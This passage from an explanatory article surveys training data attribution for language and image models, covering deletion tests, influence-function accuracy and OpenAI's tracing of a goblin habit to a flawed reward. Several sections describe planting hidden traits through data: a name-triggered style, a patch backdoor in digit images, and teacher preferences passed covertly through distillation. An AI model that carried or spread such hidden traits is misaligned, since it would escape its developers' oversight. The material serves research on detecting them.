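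The paper, which reports no new experiments, recommends looking for a property that the influential documents share, such as a type of dialogue or a way of organising an explanation, and then testing whether that property helps to select new data. A developer could then use the property to select documents from another corpus without computing new attribution scores. But separate evidence is needed to show that the documents contributed, what they have in common, and that more documents like them would help.

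The experiments with LESS support the idea that the value of data depends on the model's current state. Without the warm-up run, selection using the original Llama 2 model's gradients averaged 46.2 on the three tests, almost the same as random selection at 46.0. With the warm-up, the average was 49.3. Xia and colleagues also trained new models on the selected data, which went beyond explaining past learning. However, LESS did not produce a general rule for choosing data, and the later comparisons cast doubt on whether the gain was worth the compute.

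The refusal experiments show that an example's past effect can be a poor guide to its future usefulness. In three of the four models, the examples that had supposedly discouraged refusal became the most useful after the researchers rewrote their answers. The best examples to rewrite also changed during training. Rewriting the highest-scored examples often had a large early effect that faded, while the effect of rewriting the lowest-scored examples tended to grow.

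The social-reasoning study does not yet show how to choose future training data. Making the model forget high-scored documents damaged one ability, but nobody has shown that adding similar documents would improve it. The model may already have learned most of what it can from such documents. Ai2 also warns against treating the result as a recommendation to add more literature.

*Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* proposes a direct test. Researchers would use attribution on one corpus to find a property, then use that property to select data from a separate corpus and train on it. They would compare the result with simpler methods, such as quality classifiers or selecting text by perplexity. Every method would get the same total compute, including any used to find the property. This condition is demanding because the social-reasoning study took about 37,000 GPU-hours, which a competing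 method could use for more training or to try other mixtures. Matlin and colleagues accept that their position fails if rules derived from attribution do not outperform the simpler methods.

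## Testing scores against models trained without the data

Most of the experiments described so far computed attribution scores first and retrained models afterwards, if at all. Sindlinger and colleagues trained the models first. They deleted every sentence they could find that contained a certain grammatical pattern or fact, trained one language model with those sentences and another without them, and checked what the first model could do that the second could not. They then tested whether attribution scores pointed to the deleted sentences.

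### Deleting a grammatical pattern or a fact

The researchers tested models on four patterns of English grammar, using pairs of sentences in which one was correct and the other incorrect. A model passes if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability. The first pattern is reflexive pronouns ("The boy hurt himself", not "The boy hurt herself"). The others are quantifiers after "there" ("There are few cars", not "There are all cars"), word order in questions ("Which girls ran?", not "Which ran girls?"), and words such as "anymore" that usually need a negative ("I'm not playing anymore", not "I'm playing anymore").

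They trained models with the GPT-2 architecture from scratch on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens of openly licensed text. The table gives the percentage of pairs that the models got right. Random guessing would give 50 per cent.

| Pattern | 68M tokens, all data | 68M tokens, pattern deleted | 5.6B tokens, all data | 5.6B tokens, pattern deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexive pronouns | 58.1 | 61.7 | 75.0 | 49.9 |
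| Words like "anymore" | 34.0 | 18.0 | 86.0 | 54.0 |
| Quantifiers after "there" | 91.7 | 68.5 | 98.1 | 91.3 |
| Question word order | 21.8 | 12.6 | 58.7 | 44.5 |

At 5.6 billion tokens, deleting the sentences reduced accuracy to around or below chance for every pattern except quantifiers, so most of the model's ability on the other patterns had come from the deleted sentences. The quantifier pattern is easy to learn, and the filter may have left enough examples to learn it from. In a hand-checked sample, that filter caught 78 per cent of the sentences with the pattern, while the filter for question word order caught only 62 per cent.

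Facts were harder to remove. The researchers trained a model on Wikipedia and counted a fact as learned only if the model ranked the right answer first in three wordings. For each learned fact, they deleted the sentences that named both of its entities, such as Warsaw and Poland. They also deleted sentences that named only one, unless that entity was very common. The retrained model still passed the ranking test for 398 of the 659 facts. It may have gotten some right by defaulting to the most common answers or by inferring them from related facts, and the filter may have missed some names.

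The retrained model also gave correct answers for 158 facts that the original got wrong. Sindlinger and colleagues suggest that deleting a name can remove a plausible wrong answer to other questions. If Warsaw is deleted, for example, a model may be more likely to choose Prague as the capital of the Czech Republic. Chance differences between the two training runs could also explain some of these gains and some of the 261 losses.

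### How many deleted sentences the scores found

To test the scores, the researchers kept only the pairs and facts that the full model got right and the retrained model got wrong. For each one, they ranked about five million sentences by their influence on the correct version minus their influence on the incorrect one, then counted how many of the top ten came from the deleted group.

The table compares gradient similarity with TrackStar, which estimates curvature from compressed gradients, and K-FAC, which is EK-FAC without the final eigenvalue correction. It gives the precision in the top ten for the model trained on 5.6 billion tokens.

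| Pattern | Pairs tested | Gradient similarity | TrackStar | K-FAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantifiers after "there" | 69 | 76.7% | 77.8% | 85.5% |
| Words like "anymore" | 33 | 34.5% | 45.2% | 50.9% |
| Question word order | 191 | 37.1% | 15.4% | 50.4% |
| Reflexive pronouns | 354 | 11.9% | 20.1% | 30.3% |

TrackStar did best on facts and K-FAC came close, but precision was at most 35 per cent on the openly licensed text and 26 per cent on Wikipedia.

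BM25, which matches words, did as well as K-FAC on word order in questions and scored 100 per cent on reflexive pronouns. The perfect score means less than it seems to because BM25 applied almost the same rule that the researchers had used to delete these sentences. They had searched for the pronouns, and "himself" and "herself" are the only words that differ between the two versions of a test sentence. BM25 did worse than the best attribution method on the other two patterns and on facts.

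A developer tracing an ordinary answer rarely has a matching wrong answer to subtract. Using only the correct sentence worked about as well as subtracting the wrong one for quantifiers, question word order and facts, but much less well for reflexive pronouns and words like "anymore".

The amount of training data made little difference to precision, except for reflexive pronouns, where precision was clearly higher for the models trained on the least data. Yet deleting the sentences with reflexive pronouns from 68 million tokens of training data had not reduced accuracy. Scores can therefore find sentences that contain a pattern even when there is no evidence that the model learned the pattern from them.

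To check whether the scores measured only resemblance, Sindlinger and colleagues also scored pairs for which the deletion had made no difference. If they did, they would be equally precise on both sets. Precision was nearly always higher on the pairs that depended on the deleted sentences, but the gap was small for reflexive pronouns and question word order.

### The other high-scored sentences

Many of the remaining high-scored sentences were relevant to the grammar. A sentence like "the boy hurt his knee" contains no reflexive pronoun, but it could help a model learn that "himself" goes with "boy". For "not playing anymore", some sentences contained only a negation and others only a word like "anymore". Sindlinger and colleagues cite an experiment by William Dai and colleagues on 15 grammatical patterns. Removing the most influential sentences that the filters had not matched reduced accuracy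 more than removing random ones, so at least some of these unmatched sentences do teach the pattern.

For facts, 66 per cent of K-FAC's top ten sentences on Wikipedia named only one of the two entities, and 19 per cent named both. The test counted sentences that named only one as misses, although the researchers had deleted many such sentences too, so the reported precision is probably too low.

Fragments without a main verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23.", made up 22 per cent of the top ten. Most named one of the right entities, so they overlap with the groups above. The researchers blame rescaling every gradient to the same length, which gives a single name a large weight in a very short text. In the RepT experiments, leaving gradients unscaled had also favoured short answers, so neither choice removes the bias towards short texts.

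### Unfinished training and approximate curvature

The influence formula assumes a fully trained model. *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) computed scores at checkpoints saved during fine-tuning. The influence methods' accuracy was poor and unstable even as training converged, while comparing the model's hidden states gave accurate results throughout.

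Errors in the curvature estimate had a smaller effect on precision than on the order of individual sentences. Sindlinger and colleagues compared several ways of computing K-FAC scores. Restoring the eigenvalue correction changed average precision only from 55.9 to 56.1 per cent and left the rankings almost identical, with a Spearman correlation of at least 0.97. Another version, which compresses the queries' gradients instead of the training examples', agreed with the rest at only 0.20 to 0.75. Yet its precision was at most six percentage points below the best version's. Two ways of computing the same formula can thus find the same kind of sentence while disagreeing about which particular sentences matter. (This comparison used only 16 pairs per pattern.)

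### Variation between training runs

Even exact retraining gives a noisy answer, because random starting parameters and data order change the resulting model. Suppose that deleting a document raises the loss on a query by 0.001, while the loss varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.01. With k runs of each kind, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of

0.01 × √(2/k).

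Reducing this error to half the size of the effect would take 800 runs with the document and 800 without it. Sindlinger and colleagues had the resources for only one run per condition. Their models started from the same parameters but were trained on the data in different orders.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues treat the result of training as a distribution of possible models and ask how that distribution changes with the data. The average alone can miss an important effect. Suppose that every model trained without a certain document refuses 50 per cent of dangerous requests. With the document, half of the models refuse 90 per cent and the other half refuse 10 per cent. The document doesn't change the average refusal rate, but a developer who trains only once would want to know about its effect.

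*LoRIF* directly tested single removals on a small GPT-2 model with only 1,024 training examples, so that each example made up about a thousandth of the data. The experiment removed 50 randomly chosen examples one at a time and repeated each comparison with 50 random seeds, which took about 2,500 training runs. The measured effects had an average Spearman correlation of 0.40 with LoRIF's scores and 0.36 with those of LoGra, an earlier method that also compresses gradients.

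Noise in the retraining limits how high these correlations can be. If half of the variation in the measured effects were noise, even a perfect method would reach a correlation of only about √0.5, or 0.71. A measured value of 0.40 would then correspond to a true correlation of about 0.56. The scores contain information about single examples, but a developer could not trust them to decide whether a particular example did harm.

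Removing one document at a time also misses effects that appear only when a whole group is removed. If two documents state the same fact and either is enough to teach it, a model trained without just one of them still learns the fact. Adding the two documents' scores would not reveal the effect of removing both.

### What "without this example" means

Some disagreements between scores and retraining are not errors at all. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, write the influence of a training example on a query q as

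I = E[B(q; θ′) − B(q; θ)].

Here B stands for the measured behaviour, θ for the original model's parameters, θ′ for the parameters after the change, and E for an average over random variation. The definition does not specify which behaviour to measure, what to do to the example, or how to train the model after the change.

In the four-number example, deleting the 3 raises the query's loss by 0.72, halving its weight raises the loss by 0.30, and replacing the 3 with another 3 changes nothing. These effects are exact and they differ, so developers who plan to rewrite an example need a different calculation from those who plan to delete it.

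The order of training examples also affects their influence. If each training step moved the estimate halfway towards the next number, the last of the four numbers would have a weight of one half in the result and the first a weight of one sixteenth. The usual influence formula ignores order, and Sindlinger and colleagues did not test whether scores work better for sentences that a model saw early or late.

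To separate the effect of how influence is defined from errors in estimating it, Li and Zhao's team used a simple classifier of clothing images with a single best solution, for which they could compute each kind of influence exactly. The rankings of training examples differed between deleting an example and giving it more weight, and between measuring the model's loss and measuring its raw output for the correct class. The ranking based on one further training step was nearly unrelated to the ranking based on the influence function, which estimates where training would settle after a small change in an example's weight.

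Gradient similarity estimates the effect of one further training step, whereas Sindlinger and colleagues were interested in models trained from the start without the data. This difference may partly explain the method's weak results in their experiment. The classifier experiment also showed errors in the approximation itself. When the researchers held the estimated quantity fixed, the formulas became less accurate as the change to the model grew, so a score can accurately predict the effect of slightly reducing the data's weight but not the effect of deleting it.

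### The linear datamodelling score

The most common summary of how well scores predict retraining is the linear datamodelling score (LDS). Researchers calculate it in four steps:

1. Draw many random subsets of the training data, often half of it each time.
2. Train a model on each subset and measure its output on the query.
3. Predict each output by adding up the attribution scores of the examples in that subset.
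4. Calculate the Spearman correlation between the predicted and actual outputs across the subsets, then average it over queries.

*LoRIF* drew 100 random halves of a Wikipedia dataset, trained five small GPT-2 models on each half (500 in total), and averaged the five models' outputs for each half to reduce noise.

| Method | LDS |
|---|---|
| EK-FAC | 0.394 |
| LoRIF, best setting | 0.343 |
| LoGra, best setting | 0.312 |
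| TrackStar, best setting | 0.262 |
| Gradient similarity | 0.058 |
| Similarity of hidden states | 0.010 |

A high LDS supports using the scores to predict how a model would change if a random part of its training data were removed. It is weaker support for deleting the top-ranked examples. A random half of the data contains about half of those examples, so the test almost never includes a dataset that lacks all of them. The LDS also doesn't measure how accurately the scores predict the size of an effect, because it compares only ranks.

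The four-number example shows that scores can have a high LDS and still rank some subsets poorly. Across the six possible pairs, the scores have an LDS of 0.90. Almost all of this comes from the 10, since every pair that contains it gives a bad estimate. Among the three pairs without the 10, the correlation is zero. The scores predict that 1 and 2 make the best pair, but the best pair is 1 and 3, because their average is exactly 2. The scores would not help a developer who had already deleted the 10 decide what to delete next.

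Retraining models with 7 and 70 billion parameters would have taken too much compute, so LoRIF trained each finished model for one more step on the top-ranked examples and measured how much the query's probability rose. On the small model, this measure mostly agreed with the LDS. However, it tests the effect of training on the examples again rather than of leaving them out.

### Repeated facts and distracting text

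Yu and colleagues tested how the training data affects the accuracy of attribution methods. They fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on 50 invented functions, each of which always returned the same value, so the model could learn each value only from the documents about that function. They then varied the number of documents per function and measured what share of the right documents each method found.

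With one document per function, TRAK, another method that compresses gradients, found about 90 per cent of the right documents and EK-FAC 70 per cent. With 50 documents per function, TRAK found fewer than 10 per cent and EK-FAC 45 per cent. When distracting documents copied the format of the queries, TRAK found almost none of the right ones, and EK-FAC also did worse. Increasing the number of functions had much less effect. BM25 did well throughout because the function names were distinctive.

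Repetition also matters because deleting one of 50 documents that teach the same value may have no effect. The correct score for each document could then be zero, but the test still counts all 50 as correct answers. This cannot explain the whole decline, because EK-FAC and gradient similarity found nearly all the documents when they used the log-odds gradients and token selection described earlier. Averaging over whole documents had hidden information that the gradients still contained.

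Yu and colleagues also tested their changes by deleting the top-ranked documents from an existing collection of factual text, retraining with eight random seeds and measuring how much factual accuracy fell. With the largest deletion, using log-odds gradients in TRAK increased the fall from 8 to 40 per cent, and making both changes to EK-FAC increased it from 30 to 46 per cent. The new scores therefore identified documents that had a larger effect on the model, not only documents that looked more relevant.

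### How far methods agree with each other

When retraining is too expensive, a developer might hope to rely on agreement between several methods instead. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 methods on 35 fine-tuned models, made from seven base models and five datasets. The methods used gradients, the model's internal states, separate text-embedding models or word matching.

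Rankings agreed moderately at best within a family of methods and very little between families. Rankings from gradient methods were almost uncorrelated with those from text embeddings. The pattern was similar across models, so it probably wasn't an accident of one training run.

The researchers also tested whether one method's scores could predict which of two documents another method would rank higher. Guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75 per cent only when both methods belonged to the same family. Between families, it exceeded 65 per cent only for word matching and text embeddings.

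Some pairs of gradient methods did well on this test even though their rankings were barely correlated on average. Schoenegger and Roth conclude that methods can agree on the relative importance of documents while disagreeing on the full ranking. But apart from ties, two rankings put a share (1 + τ)/2 of all document pairs in the same order, where τ is Kendall's rank correlation, so near-zero correlation should mean about 50 per cent agreement. A less encouraging explanation is that the methods may agree on some queries and rank documents in nearly the opposite order on others. The pair could still do well on the prediction test, because it fits a separate weight for each query and a negative weight reverses the order. In that case, a developer could not substitute one method for the other without knowing which queries they agree on.

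Methods can also agree because they make the same mistake. The researchers read the documents that different methods grouped together and found that gradients, hidden states and text embeddings all put refusals of unsafe requests with statements about a model's knowledge cutoff. In both kinds of text, the assistant tells the user what it cannot do, but a model learns very different things from them.

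### The 2024 case against influence functions

Li and colleagues (2024) concluded that influence functions perform poorly on language models in most settings. They tested influence methods with and without curvature on Llama 2 and Mistral models fine-tuned with LoRA, and compared them with hidden-state similarity. In one test, the training data contained 20 harmful examples and either 20 or 230 harmless ones. With 20 harmless examples, every influence method ranked a harmful example first at least 92.5 per cent of the time for the Llama model. With 230, they did so at most 7.3 per cent of the time, compared with 97.7 per cent for hidden-state similarity.

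The advantage of hidden states was smaller further down the list. With 230 harmless examples, the top 20 examples ranked by hidden states included only about half of the harmful ones for Llama and 16 per cent for Mistral. The researchers also assumed that the harmful examples were the most influential. They had shown that the harmful examples together made the model unsafe, but not that each one mattered more than every harmless example.

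Besides unfinished training, they proposed two explanations for the failures. The first was that damping overwhelms the curvature term, leaving an influence function as little more than gradient similarity. Their methods did give similar results with and without curvature. But in a small language model with all its parameters trained, adding curvature to the same compressed gradients raised the LDS from 0.058 to 0.312. Paulo and colleagues found only a slight benefit from curvature in LoRA fine-tuning on bad advice, which fits the 2024 result better.

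The second explanation was that changes in parameters do not track changes in behaviour. Fine-tuning on harmless data and on harmful data moved Llama's parameters the same distance, 0.13, but harmful requests then succeeded 0.48 per cent of the time after the harmless data and 90.95 per cent after the harmful data. This objection is weak because an influence function uses the direction of the change as well as its length. For example, if the gradient of the query's loss is (10, 0), then to first order a parameter shift of (0.13, 0) changes the loss by 1.3, while a shift of (0, 0.13) has no effect.

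Later tests with planted examples also gave negative results. The plain influence function ranked few of the harmful examples highly in the RepT experiments, and EK-FAC did not clearly outperform random removal on risky financial advice. Influence functions have done better in retraining tests. Paulo and colleagues used EK-FAC to make models more or less misaligned, and Sindlinger and colleagues found that K-FAC often recovered the sentences a model had learned from.

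Similarity of hidden states, the preferred alternative in 2024, has done badly in some later tests. Its LDS was almost zero, and it was weak at finding the documents behind Yu and colleagues' invented functions. It works well for finding training examples of the same kind as the query, which is what most of the 2024 tests measured, but this doesn't guarantee that it can predict what a model would do without those examples.

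## Effects that no single example carries

*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński et al., 2026) describes training examples that have little effect alone but teach a model a trait once a developer adds clean examples. The name comes from homeopathy, a pseudoscience in which diluting a remedy supposedly strengthens it. Each example's effect depends on the others in the dataset, so there is no fixed effect for an attribution score to estimate.

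### Old bird names and mislabelled digits

One experiment uses 208 bird names from John James Audubon's *Birds of America* (1838) that have since fallen out of use. In each training example, a user called Michael asks for a kind of bird and the assistant answers with one of these names. Earlier work showed that training on such answers can make GPT-4.1 write as if it were the nineteenth century, even on other subjects.

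The researchers fine-tuned two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4b, on 600 of these examples. They then asked general questions in Michael's name, and an LLM judge counted at most 10 per cent of the answers as sounding nineteenth-century. Next they added 20,000 examples in which James or Alice makes the same request and gets a name that is still in use, taken from the same book. The share rose to 71.9 per cent for Qwen and 77.3 per cent for Gemma when Michael asked, and stayed low when the questions came from people with other names. The researchers found their judge lenient, so the true rates are probably lower, but that does not explain the rise.

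A second experiment shows the same effect in a small classifier of handwritten digits. The training set had 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 with a white patch in the corner and the wrong label, 7. It also had 2,000 correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 without the patch. The classifier read a 5, 6, 8 or 9 with the patch as a 7 9.8 per cent of the time. Adding 9,000 correctly labelled images of 0 to 4 without the patch raised this to 60.5 per cent. Adding 9,000 more images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 instead lowered it to 6.2 per cent, so the amount of data did not cause the increase.

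In the original digit data, a classifier could fit the wrong labels by learning that every digit from 0 to 4 is a 7. The clean images rule that out, which leaves the patch as the explanation.

### A regression with two possible explanations

Clarke and colleagues turn this idea into a small regression model. In the bird data, two things could explain the old-fashioned style: the task of naming a bird, and the name Michael. Let t be the part of the style that the model attributes to the task and m the part it attributes to the name. With n old-name examples and k clean ones, training minimises

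n(1 − t − m)² + k t² + t² + 30m².

The first term covers the old-name examples, which have both features and the full style, counted as 1. The second covers the clean examples, which have the task but none of the style. The last two are penalties for moving away from the original model. The penalty on m is larger because a name is a small part of a prompt, so the model has to change more to make use of it. (These penalties are the paper's illustrative values divided by 50.) Setting the slopes to zero gives

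m = 1 / (1 + 30/n + 30/(1 + k)).

The table shows the result for 100 old-name examples.

| Clean examples (k) | Attributed to the task (t) | Attributed to the name (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.96 | 0.03 |
| 29 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| 299 | 0.07 | 0.71 |
| 2,999 | 0.01 | 0.76 |

A general question from Michael contains the name but not the bird task, so only m affects the answer. Without clean examples, the model learns the style but associates it with the bird task, which the test questions never include.

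The same formula gives exact influence scores. Giving one old-name example slightly more weight changes m at a rate of 30m²/n², which is about 0.000003 with no clean examples and 0.0017 with 2,999. The score of the same text therefore rises about 570-fold. For a clean example, the rate is 30m²/(1 + k)². With 29 clean examples, each scores 11 times as high as an old-name example, although its text contains nothing old-fashioned. An LLM judge looking for nineteenth-century style would rank the clean examples last.

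The behaviour also cannot be divided between the two groups. With 2,999 clean examples, removing all the old names lowers m from 0.76 to 0, and removing all the clean examples lowers it to 0.03. These losses total 1.49, almost twice the original 0.76.

An attribution score therefore depends on the rest of the dataset as well as on the example. If a developer tests a new batch of data alone and finds no effect, the merged dataset could still produce one. Recomputing the scores after the merge could help, since the influence formula uses a model trained on all the data. Clarke and colleagues retrained models on different mixtures but did not test whether any attribution method would have detected the effect.

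The regression is a hypothesis about the mechanism, and it fits only some of the results. It predicts that clean examples must share the task, which is consistent with the bird experiment, where general instruction data had no effect. It also predicts that examples with the trait do little by themselves, however many there are, but in another experiment Gemma learned a trait from 50,000 of them alone. The researchers did not find the effect with the risky financial advice that Rosser, Lee and colleagues had used to check their filters, because that advice makes a model misaligned on its own.

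### Traits inherited from a teacher model

Developers often train a student model on a teacher model's answers, a practice called distillation. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le et al., 2025) showed that a student can pick up a teacher's traits from text unrelated to those traits. In the best-known example, a teacher that preferred owls wrote sequences of numbers, and a student trained on the numbers came to prefer owls too. The student must start from the same base model as the teacher, or one close to it. Other researchers have shown that harmful traits can pass between models in the same way.

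Reading such data is useless for attribution, because the lists of numbers contain no reference to owls that a person, a classifier or a word search could find. The examples may still differ in their effects. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) finds that a teacher's outputs favour the trait on average, but by varying amounts, and that these small effects accumulate over training. Examples chosen by how strongly they favour the trait transferred it more strongly than random ones in all six combinations of model and trait.

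Suppose the pushes follow a bell curve with an average of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 1. About 48 per cent of the examples then push the student away from the trait. But 10,000 examples have an expected total push of 500, with a standard deviation of only 100, so the student almost certainly moves towards the trait, even though no single example matters much. If somebody could measure every push exactly, removing the 200 examples that push hardest towards the trait would cancel nearly the whole effect. A trait spread thinly over a dataset is therefore hard to trace mainly because the scores have to be very accurate.

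Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, found that the transfer works mainly through a single direction added to the student's activations. Clarke and colleagues looked for such a direction in a student trained on 100,000 number lists from a teacher that had been answering in German. The student never replied in German, but its activations had shifted towards German by 51 to 100 units, depending on the prompt. For comparison, an instruction to answer in German shifts them by 736 units. A retraining test that counted German answers would have measured zero effect from all 100,000 examples combined.

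Some researchers search the trained student instead of looking for individual examples. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) compares the changes that different training tasks make to a model's parameters, and recovers a direction that corresponds closely to the inherited trait. It also argues that anything written by a teacher with the trait will carry the trait. If so, a record of which model wrote each example would be more useful than a ranking of the examples, because it would identify the teacher.

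### What GradDiff recovered

In *GhostBusters* (November 2026), Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda tried to trace inherited traits to the training data. They used Phantom Transfer, a collection of datasets written by teacher models with a planted preference, along with clean versions. Their method, GradDiff, identifies the trait without any advance information about it.

The detailed results come from Barlark's *Researchers Find the Ghost, Admit It Only Haunts the Lab* (2026), an AI-written summary of the post, so they need some caution. It describes four teacher models that each favoured one subject (Ronald Reagan, Catholicism, Stalin or the United Kingdom) and answered ordinary prompts. Filters had removed open references to the favourite. GradDiff labelled the four datasets US politics, devotional language, Soviet history and British spelling. These labels point to the right subject but not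 to the exact preference, and a developer who saw "British spelling" might well dismiss it as harmless. A rival method, ActDiff, gave labels less clearly connected to the favourites.

The researchers also tested how well different methods, including MAGIC, choose examples to change once the trait is known. They replaced 1 per cent of the teacher's answers with clean ones, retrained, and measured how often the student mentioned the favourite. According to *Literature Review*, a set of notes on the MAGIC paper, most attribution methods try to predict the outcome of a training procedure that varies at random, whereas MAGIC predicts how one specific model would change.

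| How the researchers chose the answers to replace | Rate of mentions, according to Barlark |
|---|---|
| No replacement | 63% |
| Random choice | 61% |
| LLM judge | 54% |
| MAGIC | 37% |
| SwapMagic, the researchers' own variant | 31% |

If these figures are right, a few examples mattered far more than the rest, as in the bell-curve calculation, and an accurate method could find them while a judge reading the text mostly could not. The judge did much better in other tests, where the researchers removed examples and the ones picked by the judge and by MAGIC gave the largest reductions. Replacing the answers generally worked better than removing the examples, but replacing answers in randomly chosen examples also helped, so part of the benefit came from the clean answers.

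These methods have not yet worked for ordinary distillation. Barlark reports that they were slow and expensive, that the researchers consider Phantom Transfer unusually easy for attribution, and that their first attempts in more realistic settings failed. A developer would also rarely have a clean counterpart for every answer.

### Removing one image or one artist

Image generators raise the same problem for a different reason. Their training data may contain so much overlapping material that no single item is necessary. Dai and Gifford measured this in *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable* (*Nature Communications*, 2026) by completely removing the influence of training images instead of estimating it. They built each generator from several separately trained diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step to produce an image, and averaged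 the models' predictions.

An example with four component models, two of them trained on each image, shows how this allows exact removal. There are six possible pairs, so six images can each have a different pair. If an image was used to train components 1 and 2, switching those two off removes all of its influence. Every other image has a different pair, so at least one of components 3 and 4 was trained on it. With 20 components and ten for each image, the number of combinations rises to 184,756, more than the number of images in the study's largest training set.

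Dai and Gifford generated an image, then generated it again from the same noise with each training item removed in turn. They call the largest resulting change the counterfactual radius. Across 24 generators trained on between 256 and 162,770 images, the radius shrank as the training set grew. This was also true when each item was every photograph of one person or every work by one artist.

A generator trained on 1,336 artworks produced an image whose closest match was *Man in Prayer*, attributed to Robert Campin or Rogier van der Weyden. Removing Campin's works made the image very different. Another generator, trained on 50,000 artworks, produced an image whose closest match was a landscape by Thomas Jones, but removing all of Jones's works left the image largely unchanged.

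The method averages several models, and an average might depend less on any one image than a single model would. To check this, the researchers also trained 1,282 ordinary models on small sets of handwritten digits, nearly all of them with one image missing. The radius again fell as the set grew, though the larger set had only 1,024 images. One image is also a smaller share of a larger dataset, which could explain the drop. To keep the share constant, the researchers divided the digits into 96 groups and removed one group at a time, and the effect still shrank as the set grew.

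"Unattributable" usually means that the image changed very little, not that it stayed identical. When digits were reduced to pure black and white, which makes an exact match possible, only 14 of 3,731 generated images stayed the same after every possible removal. WebWire's *When AI art has no author*, the press release for the study, contains the less precise claim that the generated image often "doesn't change". However, even generators trained on about a billion images produce near-copies of a training image at a rate of around one in a million, and those can be traceable.

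The study also tested attributing each generated image to the training image it most resembled. The researchers removed that training image's influence and generated the image again. If the new image still most resembled the removed one, the attribution was wrong, because the generator no longer depended on the removed image. After the researchers corrected for random changes, the share of wrong attributions rose with the size of the training set. Resemblance is therefore least reliable for models trained on large datasets, which are the ones people most want to use it on.

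### Redundancy and near-zero scores

Dai and Gifford suspect that the effect occurs because the features that matter to a generator appear in many training images, so when one image is missing, the others make up for it. If they are right, removing duplicates might make outputs easier to attribute, and language models should show the same pattern.

A simplified version of the bird-name regression shows how much of an effect single-example scores can miss when examples are redundant. Suppose that n examples all teach the same thing and training minimises n(1 − b)² + b², where b is the strength of the behaviour. The solution is b = n/(n + 1). With one example, b is 0.5, and removing that example lowers it to 0. With 100 examples, b is 0.99, and removing one lowers it by only about 0.0001. Each example's score correctly measures the effect of removing that example alone, but the 100 scores add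 up to about 0.01, roughly 1 per cent of the 0.99 lost when all 100 are removed.

In the press release, Dai argues that if removing a piece of data leaves the output unchanged, "that piece of data didn't affect the output". This is fine as a definition of leave-one-out influence, but it doesn't mean the model learned nothing from the data. Philosophers call this problem overdetermination. If two people each throw a stone hard enough to break a window, the window would still have broken if either one of them hadn't thrown, but the stones did break it.

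Redundancy and homeopathic learning are opposite kinds of interaction. The table shows the simplest case of each, with two groups of examples, A and B, and a behaviour that is either absent (0) or present (1).

| | Only A | Only B | Both | Lost by removing A from both | Gained by adding A to neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B are redundant | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A and B need each other | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

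Removing one group at a time misses redundant groups, and testing each group alone misses groups that have an effect only in combination. One proposed solution, the Shapley value, averages the effect of adding a group over every possible order. It gives A and B a score of one half in both rows. This shares credit fairly, but it doesn't show that a developer would have to remove both groups to get rid of the behaviour in the first case and only one in the second.

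Redundancy makes larger groups a better target for attribution, and Dai and Gifford say their results do not rule this out. *GUDA* attributes generated images to groups, such as an artistic style or a category of object, by using a short unlearning run to estimate what the generator would do without the group. This only works if the group contains most of the redundant examples. In the MIT experiments, all the works of one artist were often too small a group because other artists had painted similar things.

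## Human review and the decision to change the data

Attribution scores give a developer a list of examples to examine, but people still have to decide whether and how to change them. Companies seldom publish how they make these decisions. An exception is OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), which describes how staff traced an odd habit in ChatGPT to its training and then edited the data. They traced it by counting words and comparing answers, and the post does not mention attribution scores.

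### Goblins in ChatGPT

After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. Staff began checking its answers for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had noticed a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked them to check for those words too. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 per cent since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52 per cent, which did not seem alarming at the time.

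Mentions of the creatures became even more common with GPT-5.4, and staff noticed that they clustered in answers from "Nerdy", one of the personalities users could choose for ChatGPT. Its instructions asked for playful language. Nerdy accounted for 2.5 per cent of answers but 66.7 per cent of mentions of "goblin", so its answers mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other answers did.

To find out why, OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare answers that the model had written to the same tasks during reinforcement learning. In 76.2 per cent of the audited datasets, the reward for the Nerdy style gave higher scores to answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" than to answers without them. Staff also searched the SFT data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples containing the two words. Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons turned out to be part of the same habit, so a filter for goblins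 alone would have missed some of it. Most uses of "frog" were legitimate, and a filter for every animal would have deleted them too.

OpenAI describes a possible feedback loop between the reward and the SFT data. The reward makes creature words more common in the model's answers, some of those answers become SFT examples, and training on them makes the words even more common.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, which had already started training. That model used the words more than GPT-5.4 did, although it never launched with the Nerdy personality. As a stopgap, OpenAI instructed Codex not to talk about such creatures "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query" (quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*).

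The counts are good evidence of where the goblins appeared but weaker evidence of what caused them. An answer that mentions a goblin is probably more playful in other ways too, and OpenAI had designed the reward to encourage playfulness. Replacing "goblin" with a plainer word in the same answers and scoring them again would have separated the effect of the word from the effect of the playfulness around it.

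OpenAI's explanation for goblins outside the Nerdy personality is also an inference. During training, mentions of goblins rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy instructions, so OpenAI concludes that the habit spread from Nerdy responses to the others. Anything else in training that favoured creatures under all instructions would have produced the same pattern. The post reports no retraining test, and because OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the data together, a later model without goblins would not show which change had worked. Filtering alone may not have been enough, since filters failed to remove OLMo 3's habits.

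Attribution scores for GPT-5.5's SFT data might well have correctly ranked the goblin examples near the top. But if earlier models trained with the faulty reward had written those examples, a developer who deleted them but kept the reward would have had to delete similar examples before training the next model.

### Replies in the wrong language

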